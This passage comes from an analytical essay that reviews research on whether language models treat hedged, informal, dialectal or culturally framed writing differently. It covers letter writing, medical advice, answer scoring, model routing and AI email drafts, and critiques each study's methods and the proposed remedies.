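When Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common woman's or man's name to each request, none of the measures of complexity changed significantly. A test that varied only names would therefore have missed the model's reaction to style. The researchers point out that the results also apply to anyone who writes in the hedged style. Since women hedge only slightly more than men on average, the typical difference between women's and men's letters would be smaller than the table suggests.

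### Did the models copy the style of the request?

A model might write plainly because the user did. Van Koevering and Field call this explanation mirroring, and they tested it in two ways. First, they measured how well each property of a request predicted the same property of the response. The formality of the requests explained at most 8 percent of the variation in the formality of the responses. The strongest relationship, for the number of different words in job applications, explained 34 percent. Second, they checked whether the responses picked up hedges and similar features from the requests, and whether these accounted for the plainer writing. Some features carried over, but they explained only part of the difference. They conclude that mirroring cannot account for the results.

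The first check is weaker than it looks. Responses vary mainly because the tasks do, and a visa letter will differ from a complaint about a homework grade however the user asks for it. Mirroring could explain little of this variation, as the low percentages show, and still explain the gap between two versions of one task, because that gap is small. In emails, the hedged and direct requests differed by about 15 points of formality and the responses by 2.9, so a model that carried over about a fifth of the difference would produce the whole gap.

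Comparing the pairs with one another would be more informative. If mirroring is the cause, the pairs whose requests differ most in formality should also have the responses that differ most. The politeness result is better evidence against simple copying, because the requests differed hugely in politeness but the responses showed no corresponding difference.

Some of the gap may also come from the model's remarks to the user. In one printed example, the direct request is "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team", and the response starts with the subject line. The hedged request starts "Let's compose an email together", and the response opens with 28 words addressed to the user, beginning "I'd be happy to help you". Van Koevering and Field don't mention removing such openings before measuring formality. The opening here has an F-measure of about 50, so in a 200-word response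 it would lower the score by nearly two points even if the email itself were as formal as the one written for the direct request.

Sometimes the rewriting changed the task. One user wanted help with an email to a professor, but the hedged version asked for guidance on "how to write" one. Another user wanted a better cover letter for a sailing instructor. The hedged version added that the letter should sound "more engaging" and bring out the instructor's passion for the water, which would probably lead a model to write less formally. Three people compared 60 rewrites with the originals, and the majority judged that 57 kept the same task, so serious changes were probably uncommon.

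Raters also found the hedged requests less realistic, scoring them 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for real requests. The hedged email requests averaged nine hedges each, whereas only about 5 percent of full sentences in WildChat contain any. As in the interview benchmark, the test used much more hedging than most people would.

### Is a plainer letter a worse letter?

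Van Koevering and Field worry that simpler documents could make women seem less competent at work, but that depends on the reader. Many people find plain letters easier to follow, and a job application that takes 13 years of schooling to understand is not simple. Still, a user who wanted an impressive letter could be disappointed, and a reader who associates long words with ability might prefer the response to the direct request.

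The researchers made a small start on this question by showing GPT-4 78 pairs of job applications and 27 pairs of resignation letters, all of which it had written, and asking which author in each pair seemed more competent. It chose the response to the direct request 25 times and the response to the hedged request 11 times, and called 67 pairs a tie. If the two were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. The result was 39 to 34, with 32 ties, when GPT-4 judged which author seemed more powerful. GPT-4's judgments can't replace a recruiter's, but the ties suggest that most of the differences were hard to notice.

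A difference of half a grade in reading difficulty would probably barely change a model evaluator's score either. Walsh and Ivan's results for their GPT-5 scoring system imply a change of less than 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Long words may affect other evaluators' scores more, but a user would lose out only if their score were very close to a pass mark.

Help with programming is easier to judge because people can run the code or measure its maintainability. For *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues collected 90 coding conversations from 30 students and scientific staff. They gave 34 of the requests to seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Direct and indirect requests produced code of similar quality, and the users' satisfaction did not differ.

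This pilot study was too small to rule out a modest difference. Its indirect requests included conventional ones such as "Can you do this?", and both women and men preferred indirect forms. The result is reassuring about ordinary polite requests but does not extend to hints. When Janzen and colleagues deliberately varied the style of requests in a separate simulation, style did affect the code's length and how easy it would be to maintain.

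### Patients who sound unsure or dramatic

Medical advice is a more serious test, since telling a patient to stay at home can harm them. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) used 61 invented cancer cases, each with a message from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages in several ways. For the "uncertain" version, it was told to make the patient sound more unsure, using words such as "maybe", "sort of" and "suppose". For the "colourful" version, it added exclamations such as "good heavens" and "wow", and intensifiers such as "really" and "very". Simple programs made other changes, such as inserting typos or extra spaces.

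Four models answered each message three times. They included GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, and all four are now old. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer included advice to manage at home, visit a clinic or have something like a laboratory test.

To allow for noise, the researchers subtracted the rate at which repeated answers to the original messages differed. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for the question of whether the patient should manage at home. The last column shows changes that contradicted a clinician's judgement, which was available for only some cases.

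| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All in lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Colourful wording had the largest effect in every column, but putting the whole message in lower case shifted the advice towards self-care nearly as often, and the margins of error overlap. Uncertain wording caused this shift less often than lower case or stray spaces. The models were clearly unreliable, but these figures give little reason to think they treated hesitant patients worse than patients whose messages contained a meaningless formatting change.

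The table also doesn't show that uncertain patients received less care overall, because the third column counts changes towards self-care without subtracting changes away from it. If both columns are shares of the same cases, then of the 9.8 extra changes for uncertain wording, 3.0 went towards self-care and 6.8 went away from it. An unsure patient would more often have gained a recommendation to seek help than lost one. On the separate question of visiting a clinic, though, the extra changes went towards fewer visits. Gourabathina and colleagues write that overall accuracy did not change, and that they aimed to show that responses change, not that any one kind of change will reliably occur.

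MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home, but in the paper that is how often advice changed in either direction. The paper's figure for changes towards self-care is about 5 percent.

The prompt for the uncertain rewrite asked for real doubt, which a doctor could reasonably take into account, so the result is weak evidence about patients who hedge to be polite. Recommending less care in response to colourful wording is harder to justify, because adding "very" to "bad headache" makes the symptom more serious, if it changes the meaning at all. However, "good heavens" is theatrical, and the result may not apply to the many people who write casually without it.

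Human doctors may be less affected by language style than models are. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when the style changed but the clinical content stayed the same. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on the patient-message study, also told MIT News that follow-up work had found models to be "fragile to changes that human clinicians are not".

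### When patients tell the story themselves

Real patients' accounts often differ from textbook cases in more than a few words. Patients mention their jobs and families, and they may describe a symptom by comparing it to something else. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a Gemini model retell 1,000 cases from American medical examinations in three ways. The first version kept a clinician's voice, the second had the patient talk about money and work, and the third had the patient talk about family, tradition and the body in metaphors. A second check confirmed that every original fact remained.

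Twelve open models then chose from the examination's multiple-choice answers. They were wrong on 36.5 percent of the clinical versions and 46.2 percent of the patients' versions, a relative increase of about a quarter. All 12 did worse on both kinds of patient story, and the larger models were not clearly less affected.

One dementia case shows how a way of speaking can mislead a model. The clinical version says that the patient has "no hallucinations". In the culturally framed version, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". With the clinical version, eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease, the diagnosis that fits. With the patient's own words, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. The models apparently responded to the mention of phantoms and overlooked the patient's denial.

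The two kinds of text differ in more than voice. The patients' stories averaged 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical versions. Most of the stories added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, and about half did not give the patient's age in figures. The Gemini model also wrote the stories at a higher temperature.

Singh and colleagues tested several of these differences. Accuracy fell by about as much for shorter stories as for longer ones, and the amount of added medical detail made no clear difference. By accident, 84 of the stories about money and work also contained the complete original case, word for word. The models still did 6.8 points worse on these than on the clinical versions. Missing information can't explain that gap, though the extra material could have distracted the models.

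The researchers therefore don't attribute the whole fall to register. The cause may matter less to patients than the result, because people who speak this way tend to give the extra detail too. A bigger limitation is that the largest model tested has 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and most people consult much stronger systems. Three physicians also rated the culturally framed stories as the least realistic, so the experiment cannot show how often real patients would have this problem.

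Most consultations with a chatbot also last more than one message. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations in which users write in an assertive or a mitigated style before they ask a health question. Each simulated user also has a first language, a level of education and sometimes an insurance status. A fall in accuracy averaged over all these users would not show that style caused it, so a test of style would have to compare assertive and mitigated users who are otherwise alike.

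### Advice that varies with the earlier conversation

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, kept the question the same and varied the conversation before it. They took 8,011 real chats between chatbots and 1,396 people who had given details such as their sex, age and ethnicity. They put each chat before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Each question contained everything needed to answer it, so the answer should not have depended on who was asking.

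Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B nevertheless gave different answers to different groups. In some of the five areas, the answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, differed significantly on more than half the questions. The models recommended lower salaries for non-White users and higher ones for women than for men. But Llama 3 was more likely to advise Black users than White users to seek medical attention, so the differences didn't always mean less help for a disadvantaged group.

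"More than half the questions" refers to those with a statistically significant shift. Each question was asked after thousands of chats, so even a tiny shift in the probability of a "yes" can be significant. For gender and ethnicity, the average shifts charted appear to be about 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would move a 50 percent chance of "yes" to at most about 52.5 percent. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to show.

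Unlike most tests of style, the experiment uses language that people really wrote, but it doesn't control for content. The chats differ in topic, in what users reveal about their lives and in how the chatbot replied. If older people talk more about retirement, a model could respond to that topic rather than to their style. Kearney and colleagues call all of this "sociolinguistic" information, but the results can't show how much of the difference between groups comes from wording. A follow-up could paraphrase every chat into the same neutral style. Any remaining difference between groups would have to come from content.

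### Questions in African American and Indian English

Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, tested whether models answer factual questions less accurately in two varieties of English. Although "register" appears in the title, the experiment concerns dialect and the English of language learners.

A program converted standard English questions into African American English and Indian English by applying grammatical rules. For example, "when did X air" became "when X air". After Claude Opus checked that the meaning was the same, 279 questions remained. Three models then answered every version.

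| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

Claude Opus, the strongest of the three models, had the largest drop in accuracy. It answered about 22 fewer questions correctly in African American English than in standard English, and about 33 fewer in Indian English. Both drops are statistically significant, as is Llama 3.1 8B's drop in Indian English. The smallest model answered so few questions correctly in any variety that its accuracy could not fall much.

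Koul writes that the model checking the meaning was not one of those being tested, but both were versions of Claude Opus. This makes the result more puzzling, because the checker had accepted that all the wordings asked the same thing and so could recognise the meaning when it saw them together. It may be harder to recover the meaning from the single wording a user supplies. The conversions could also be awkward in ways that real speakers are not, and people had validated only the rules for African American English.

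The study is mainly about routing. To save money, some services send questions that look easy to a small model and questions that look hard to a large one, and they may judge difficulty by length. Koul applied a length-based rule to 37,704 sentences by English learners and to corrected versions of them. The learner's version went to a weaker model than the corrected one in 1,272 pairs and to a stronger model in 474. In the other 95 percent of pairs, both versions went to the same model. Learners often leave out small words such as "the", so their sentences are shorter and more likely to be sent to the weaker model.

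The same thing happened to the converted questions. Of the 279 in Indian English, 101 went to a weaker model than their standard versions did, and 34 went to a stronger one. This did not measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so short that their length had little to do with their difficulty.

Routing by length could also affect casual writers. A service that judges difficulty by length might send "Chest kinda tight since yesterday" to a weaker model because it is shorter than a full sentence about the same symptom. This could happen even if no model had been trained to penalize slang. However, Koul did not test casual wording, and a chatty message can easily be longer than a formal one.

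### Email drafts in somebody else's style

A writing tool can also change how its users sound. Sakai and colleagues asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor in their own languages, one asking for a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. Everyone wrote the first email without AI help. For each of the other two, they could click a button to see an AI draft, then edit or ignore it. One of these drafts was low-context and the other was high-context.

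Without AI, the Japanese emails had significantly more of the markers the researchers counted per 100 words than the American ones. The table shows how the average changed when people had a draft.

| Writers | With a low-context draft | With a high-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

The Japanese and American groups both moved towards the style of the draft, and moved much further when it clashed with their usual style. For example, an American who saw the high-context draft for a disagreement wrote to the supervisor, "I apologize for the inconvenience during your busy schedule". Another American, writing without AI, expressed the same kind of disagreement as "I think we need to stick to our basics".

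The larger shift does not mean that people were more easily influenced by a draft that clashed with their norms. On average, 87 percent of the words in Japanese participants' final emails came from the draft when it clashed, compared with 90 percent when it didn't. For Americans, the figure was about 94 percent with either draft. If an American who normally uses six markers per 100 words submits each draft unchanged, a draft with seven markers moves the email by one, and a draft with 11 moves it by five. The second shift is larger only because that draft was further from the person's usual style to begin with.

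Individual differences in style almost disappeared when people used the same draft. In the statistical model, the change in markers from a person's unaided email to the one written with the draft was 0.93 lower for each extra marker in the unaided email. Two colleagues who differed by ten markers when writing alone would therefore differ by less than one when using the same draft. Some of this narrowing would have happened without the draft, because one email is a rough measure of anyone's style and the next email was about a different situation. A second unaided email from each person would have shown how much.

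Sakai and colleagues generated many drafts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked the scenarios and drafts with the greatest contrast in style. This gave the experiment its best chance of finding an effect, but the drafts don't represent what the tools normally produce. In ordinary use, the mismatch would often be smaller. The models' drafts scored 10.5 on average when the prompt was in Japanese and 7.8 when it was in English, so a Japanese employee who asks for help in Japanese would tend to get a draft with more of the expected apologies and polite forms.

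The analysis also excluded anyone who did not ask for both drafts, which left out 36 percent of the Americans but only 3 percent of the Japanese participants. Some of those who declined the help said they wanted to express themselves in their own words. The average effect on all Americans would therefore be smaller than the table shows.

It is unclear whether the shift does any harm, because the participants never sent the emails and no supervisor judged them. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a blunt email could damage a Japanese employee's standing with a manager. But a draft could equally help a new recruit who has not yet learned the formal language of business.

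Sakai and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in which Indian and American participants wrote with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. The Indian participants accepted 25 percent of the suggestions and the Americans 19 percent. With the suggestions, the Indians' writing became more like American writing in its cultural content and in features of style such as the variety of words. Here the shift did run mainly in one direction, because the suggestions were closer to American writing.

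The difference in acceptance could have several causes, including trust in AI. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 50 percent of Americans and 28 percent of Japanese people said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. How much a tool changes a group's writing depends on both the tool's style and the group's willingness to use it. If two groups find the style equally foreign, the writing of the group that accepts more suggestions will still change more.

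## Where does the preference come from, and can it be reduced?

There are four plausible explanations for the lower marks that models give to some informal and hedged answers. Models may learn from their training text that formal writing is better. The people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones. The scoring rubric may reward directness, or the model may miss what an indirect speaker means. Some evidence bears on each explanation, but nobody has tested them against one another. Several remedies narrow the gap in marks between styles in some models, but it is rarely clear whether the model still judges content well afterwards.

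### Formal text and good text

Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models mark down informal essays because of their training data. They argue that most of this text is formal, and that casual language appears mainly in places such as social media and forums, where the content is often poor. A model could learn to associate casual wording with weak content, and so mark down an informal essay whose content is fine.

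The study did not test where the preference comes from. Alibaba trained Qwen on much more multilingual text than Meta used for Llama, yet both models took the most points off essays for informal language. A pattern common to most large collections of text could explain this, but so could anything else the two models share, including tuning on people's ratings.

Other work offers some support. Kialy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, whose title begins *Formality is Favored*, on what models learn from conflicting information. Hofmann and colleagues' study of dialect included GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web text without tuning it on people's ratings, so any prejudice in that model must come mostly from the text. However, neither study concerns marks for informal answers.

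The explanation works less well for hedges. Research papers are formal and full of hedges, so a model that had only learned to link formality with quality should favor them. Kharchenko and colleagues suggest instead that models learn people's bias against hedging from the data, and they note that interviewers and scientists treat hedges differently. If they are right, the penalty should depend on the setting. The same hedged sentence might lower the score of a job interview answer but not of a research summary, which would be easy to test.

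### Raters and rubrics

After a model has learned from text, developers usually tune it using people's judgements of its answers. If these raters prefer polished, confident answers, the model could learn that preference and might apply it when marking other people's work. Kialy and colleagues write that this tuning overwhelmingly favours standard, edited text.

The evidence that raters cause the penalty is weak. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose jargon more often than people did, so their preference did not simply reflect human taste. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, judges marked down expressions of doubt but did not reward expressions of confidence. A better test would give the same pairs of answers to a model before and after tuning, because if the penalty is already there before tuning, the raters did not create it.

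Some of the penalty may come from the rubric. The hedging benchmark gives its top mark to candidates who show competence "accurately, consistently, independently". A model that applies the rubric literally could score "I always take initiative" above "I try to take initiative", because only the first claims consistency.

But the rubric can't explain the whole preference. Gemma 2 2B gave 2 out of 5 to a candidate who said "I try to understand different perspectives and mediate to find a solution". According to Kharchenko and colleagues, the model's explanation focused on a lack of assertiveness, which isn't in the rubric. Llama and Qwen also marked informal essays down even when told to ignore style.

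Some of the benchmark's examples are less convincing. Phi-4 gave a 2 to an answer that begins "It's an approach where applications are broken into smaller services". Kharchenko and colleagues present this as a reaction to hedging, but the part of the answer they print contains no hedge.

### A test of indirect meaning in Nigeria

A model can't give credit for a hint it doesn't understand. *The Register Gap* (Achi, 2026) tested how well models interpret Nigerian public discourse, where the same words can carry opposite meanings. "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation but sarcastic when said to a mechanic who has returned a car still faulty for the third time.

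Achi wrote 30 short messages, nearly all with a description of the situation, and labelled each for features such as the variety of English, the literal sentiment, the speaker's real intention and any irony. Three models then labelled the messages, once with only a list of possible labels and once with guidance that defined the labels and explained how to use the context. The overall score is a weighted average out of 100.

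| Model and measure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, variety of English | 33.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, speaker's intention | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, irony | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, overall score | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5, overall score | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, overall score | 65.4 | 64.5 |

The "register gap" in the title is the 40-point rise in the first row. Achi uses "register" to mean whether a message is in Standard English, Nigerian English, Nigerian Pidgin or a mixture, which is closer to dialect than to formality. The guidance defined these categories with examples, so some of the gain probably comes from learning Achi's category boundaries.

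The second row matters more for style penalties. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the speaker's intention in 26 of the 30 messages with or without guidance, so recognizing the variety better did not help it understand more messages. The high score counts against the idea that models routinely miss indirect meaning. But with only 30 messages, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 95 percent, and Achi warns that real messages have much less context than these.

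The remaining errors may still matter. One message invited people to a protest but was disguised as a joke about a well-known junction. The model correctly rated it as high-risk but classed it as a warning rather than a call to gather. Another message, "Dem don start again", came with no context, and the correct response was that nobody could tell what it meant. An evaluator that sees only part of a conversation also needs to be able to answer that it can't tell what a message means.

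Achi concludes that general ability and cultural competence are separate because the two stronger models scored lower than Flash, but the test is too small to establish this. Each correct label for intention adds 0.8 points to the overall score, so half a dozen labels could account for the gap between Flash and GPT-5. Each model also ran only once per condition, and Achi alone decided which labels were correct. The models are now old, and the test did not involve marking anyone's work.

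A scoring test could check whether the model misunderstands answers by asking it to restate each one in plain words before marking it. If the restatement is accurate and the mark is still low, something other than misunderstanding caused the penalty.

### Probing a model for hedged wording

Researchers can also look for information about style inside a model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns one set of numbers into another. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the numbers at one layer. If it succeeds, those numbers contain information about the property.

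Van Koevering and Field trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B, a small 28-layer model, to distinguish their hedged requests from their direct ones. The hedged requests used wording associated with women. The probe was right 96.2 percent of the time at layer 1 and 98.8 percent at layer 5, and it stayed above 96 percent through the last layer. A probe for the gender of the sign-off name reached only 71.7 percent, also at layer 5.

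The high accuracy is not surprising, since the hedged requests contained so many hedges that counting them could probably separate the two kinds of request. It is odd, though, that the probe did no better than chance before layer 1, when the model has only looked up a stored set of numbers for each word. An average of those numbers should reveal that a request is full of words like "perhaps", so the jump at layer 1 may depend partly on how the researchers fitted the probe.

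Van Koevering and Field suggest that the model may use wording as a proxy for gender, because information about both is strongest at the same layer. This is weak evidence, because they also describe the two kinds of information as largely independent within that layer, and adding a name to the request did not significantly change the letters' complexity.

Researchers tested which layers influence the output by replacing the model's activations for a hedged request with those for its direct version, one layer at a time, and measuring how much its next-word predictions changed. The effect was greatest in the early layers, at about 6.6 on their scale, but was still 5.4 at layer 22. The swap carries over every difference between the two requests, including any change in content, and the measure doesn't show whether the output became more formal. Swapping in activations from a neutral paraphrase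 would show how much of the effect comes from style.

### Features for slang across languages

Kialy and colleagues looked for representations of informal register in Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 Google model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity as a large set of features, here 131,072, of which only a few are active at once. Their sentences contained words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire", so the model had to tell the senses apart from context.

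For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active on slang uses than on literal ones, then listed the top 100 features for each language (English, Hebrew and Russian). Ten features at layer 20 were on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists shared fewer than one feature on average and never more than seven. The model therefore seems to represent slang partly in the same way across languages, though most of the listed features were on only one language's list.

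The researchers then steered the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it writes. Boosting the ten shared features made its text more casual. On a scale from 0 to 1, average formality fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal in six languages that were not used to identify the features, including Japanese and Amharic. Most of the change came from pushing towards informality. About a tenth of the texts also switched language, usually to English.

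The features may capture more than register. As slang, "fire" and "sick" are both enthusiastic praise, so some of the features could represent enthusiasm. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the slang and literal sentences can also differ in topic and emotion.

Van Koevering and Field also tried steering. They could make Llama hedge more, but the text became incoherent outside a narrow range. They conclude that the model's representation of hedging overlaps with others it needs to write coherently.

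Both teams changed what a model writes, but neither tested how it scores people's answers. Recognising slang or a hedge is not a fault, since some hedges change what an answer claims. To test whether these features contribute to a penalty, researchers would have to suppress them while the model grades formal and casual versions of the same essays. If the score gap between the versions narrowed while good essays still scored higher than bad ones, the features would be part of the cause.

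### Telling a model to ignore style

The easiest remedy to try is an instruction in the prompt. In the call-scoring audit, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues added fairness instructions to the prompts of eight models. The flip rate fell by 2.4 points on average, with changes ranging from a rise of 0.26 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to a fall of 4.23 points for Llama 4 Maverick. They report one figure per model and none for formality or directness alone, so the instructions might have reduced the effect of coaching notes without changing the effect of style.

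The baseline for these changes is also unclear. In the main results, rewriting a call changed Claude 4 Sonnet's improvement score by an average of 4.74 points, up or down. The fairness instructions reportedly reduced this average by 5.14 points, but an average absolute difference can't fall below zero, so the prompting test must have started from different figures.

Jadhav and colleagues' prompt explicitly told the models not to penalise informal language, yet they still penalised informal essays. The researchers conclude that the bias is too deep for instructions to correct. But every prompt included the instruction, so its effect is unknown. Llama took off 1.90 points with the instruction; without it, Llama might have taken off four points, which would mean the instruction more than halved the penalty, or the same 1.90, which would mean it did nothing. Grading the same answers again without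 the instruction would show how much difference it made.

Kharchenko and colleagues included a baseline when they tested three remedies for the hedging penalty. The first was an instruction to give equally strong answers the same rating whether or not they were hedged. The second added three pairs of answers to treat as equal and told the model to explain its reasoning. The third was fine-tuning, further training that changes the model itself. The table shows how many points lower the hedged answers scored on a 1-to-5 scale.

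| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Instruction, examples and reasoning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | Not trained |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | Not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Phi-4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
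| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
| Average | 0.666 | 0.596 | 0.516 | 0.228 |

The instruction alone reduced the average gap by about 11 percent, and the instruction with examples and reasoning reduced it by 23 percent. But each version widened the gap in two models. OLMoE's gap rose with the instruction alone, then fell by three quarters when the researchers added examples and reasoning. With 20 interviews in each style, some of these changes could be due to chance. A company would have to test a prompt on its own model, because a prompt that narrows the gap in one model may widen it in another.

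The examples can also remove real differences from the ratings along with the bias. In one pair, the first candidate has researched the company and learned about its recent expansion, while the second did "some research" and believes they "saw something about a recent expansion". The prompt includes an instruction to rate the two equally, but an employer who wants to know whether candidates prepared would reasonably prefer the first.

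### Training the gap away

Fine-tuning appears to be much more effective than the other methods, with a reported reduction of 66 percent. But that figure compares the five models the researchers had the resources to train with the original average of all seven, including the untrained Llama 3.3 70B, which had by far the largest gap. The five trained models started with an average gap of 0.551, so their own average fell by about 59 percent. OLMoE, which received a lighter form of training, barely changed.

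The training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = 0.5 × L_score + 0.5 × L_dist + 0.2 × L_hidden + 0.1 × L_reg

L_score is the squared difference between the model's expected scores for the hedged and confident versions of an answer. L_dist measures how much the model's probabilities for each rating from 1 to 5 differ between the two versions. L_hidden compares the model's internal states at the last layer. L_reg is 0.1 times the sum of the two squared scores.

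This formula doesn't depend on how good the answer is. A model that was certain every answer deserved a 1 would make the first two parts zero and L_reg as small as it can be. If its internal states for the two versions also matched, L would be 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a model that gave every answer a 5. The model that gave every answer a 1 would show no bias against hedging, but it would be useless for hiring. No evidence shows that the trained models became this extreme, but Kharchenko and colleagues don't report checking whether the models could still tell good answers from bad ones. A simple check would be to include confident answers that are wrong.

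Training on varied styles could avoid this flaw if people first graded the answers on content. A developer would collect formal, casual, hedged and plain answers of different quality and train the model to match the grades. The model would have to learn both what makes an answer good and which differences to ignore. This would be expensive because each language and type of question needs its own graded answers. Raters with a bias against casual speech would also pass that bias on to the model.

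Van Koevering and Field propose something similar for writing tools. They suggest training a model to suit a letter to its reader, whatever the style of the request. The models they tested already did this for politeness, which suggests that it is possible, but Van Koevering and Field did not try the training.

### Rewriting everyone into one style

Another approach is to change the model's input rather than the model. Van Koevering and Field suggest that a service could detect heavily hedged requests and standardise them automatically, or that users could run their requests through a rephrasing tool. Their experiment gives some reason to expect an effect, since direct requests led to slightly more formal letters. They also point out that users would pay for the extra processing, which in effect charges people for how they speak, and that automatic rewriting could override a style the user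 prefers.

The risk is greater when someone's mark depends on the rewrite. If a job candidate says, "I didn't get to the logs, but the index might have been missing," a tool that removes hedges could change this to "The index was missing", and the candidate would get credit for knowledge they never claimed. The tool might also correct typos without being asked, as GPT-4o did for Reber and colleagues, so candidates with poor spelling might gain more from it than candidates who hedge.

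Standardising can also remove meaning. Achi notes that Nigerian speakers who switch from Standard English to Pidgin often do so to signal sarcasm, solidarity or rising anger. If a tool turned the customer's remark to the mechanic into "You have made a great effort", a model scoring the garage's service could count a complaint as praise. Keeping the original beside the rewrite would let a person check such cases, but giving the model both would expose it to the style again.

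### Separate marks for content and delivery

The single rating in the hedging benchmark mixes how candidates speak with what they know. An employer could ask for separate marks for content and delivery, and ignore the delivery mark when it doesn't matter for the job. This keeps the information about style, but a model that penalizes hedging may still lower both marks.

In a stricter, two-step version, one model lists the claims in an answer and a second scores the list without seeing the original wording. Walsh and Ivan's scoring system, whose scores changed only slightly when the wording was simplified, works in a similar way, but they did not compare it with a system that gives a single overall score. Listing evidence is not enough by itself, since the models in the call-scoring audit had to list evidence before each verdict and rewriting the agent's words still changed some of their verdicts.

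The method also depends on the first model's list. If the list leaves out hints, indirect speakers will be at a disadvantage before scoring begins. The list must record how sure the speaker was and why, for example "thinks the index was missing, has not checked the logs". The researcher would need people to compare a sample of lists with the original answers, including answers from speakers who hedge out of politeness.

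## When is a style penalty unfair?

Scoring content and delivery separately helps only if an organisation knows when delivery should count. In some jobs it clearly should, and a model that ignored style would score applicants inaccurately. An employer or school has a weaker case when it treats its own way of speaking as a sign of competence.

### When style belongs in the mark

In January 1990, Avianca Flight 52 ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York, and 73 of the 158 people on board died. The crew had asked for "priority" and mentioned that fuel was running out, but they never told the controllers they had an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board named this failure as part of the probable cause. It is therefore fair for an examiner to mark trainee pilots down for hinting at a fuel shortage. The board also criticised the lack of standard terms for low fuel that both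 pilots and controllers understood, so an employer that requires a register should also define and teach it.

Few jobs leave so little room for error, but the same reasoning applies less strongly to others. A worried customer can act on "I sent your refund today" more easily than on "You may see some movement on your account soon". An employer may also want a certain manner for its own sake, as it might want a uniform. Applicants who know about the requirement can prepare for it or look elsewhere.

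How far this defence applies depends on the question the evaluator has to answer. "Did the agent resolve the issue?" concerns an outcome, so the agent's register shouldn't affect the answer. Indirectness matters only if it changes the outcome. If an agent hints that the customer must return a form and the customer misses the hint, the refund won't arrive and the issue is unresolved. The evaluator should look for signs of misunderstanding, such as a customer who keeps asking the same thing. It has no reason to deduct marks for a hint the customer understood.

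An evaluator asked "Was the agent professional?" has to consider style, because the question is about conduct. But "professional" can mean that the agent didn't swear, interrupt or reveal another customer's details, or that the agent spoke in the same style as the manager who wrote the question. A model with no further guidance has to rely on associations from its training, and the study of text annotation found that all 19 models rated African American English lower for professional tone. The company can reduce this risk by listing the behaviour it wants, and it can check the list against results. If customers who hear "Sorry about that" complain and call back no more often than those who hear a formal apology, the company has no reason other than taste to prefer the formal one.

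An essay marked for academic style is different because the examiner has announced that style counts. If a rubric gives style two marks out of ten, even a wholly unsuitable style should lose an essay no more than two. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, Llama deducted nearly that much from informal essays, an average of 1.90 points, although it had been instructed not to deduct any for style. "Academic style" covers both precision, which helps a reader check an argument, and conventions such as avoiding contractions. Deducting marks for breaking these conventions is fair only if the course has taught them.

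### Whose speech is the standard?

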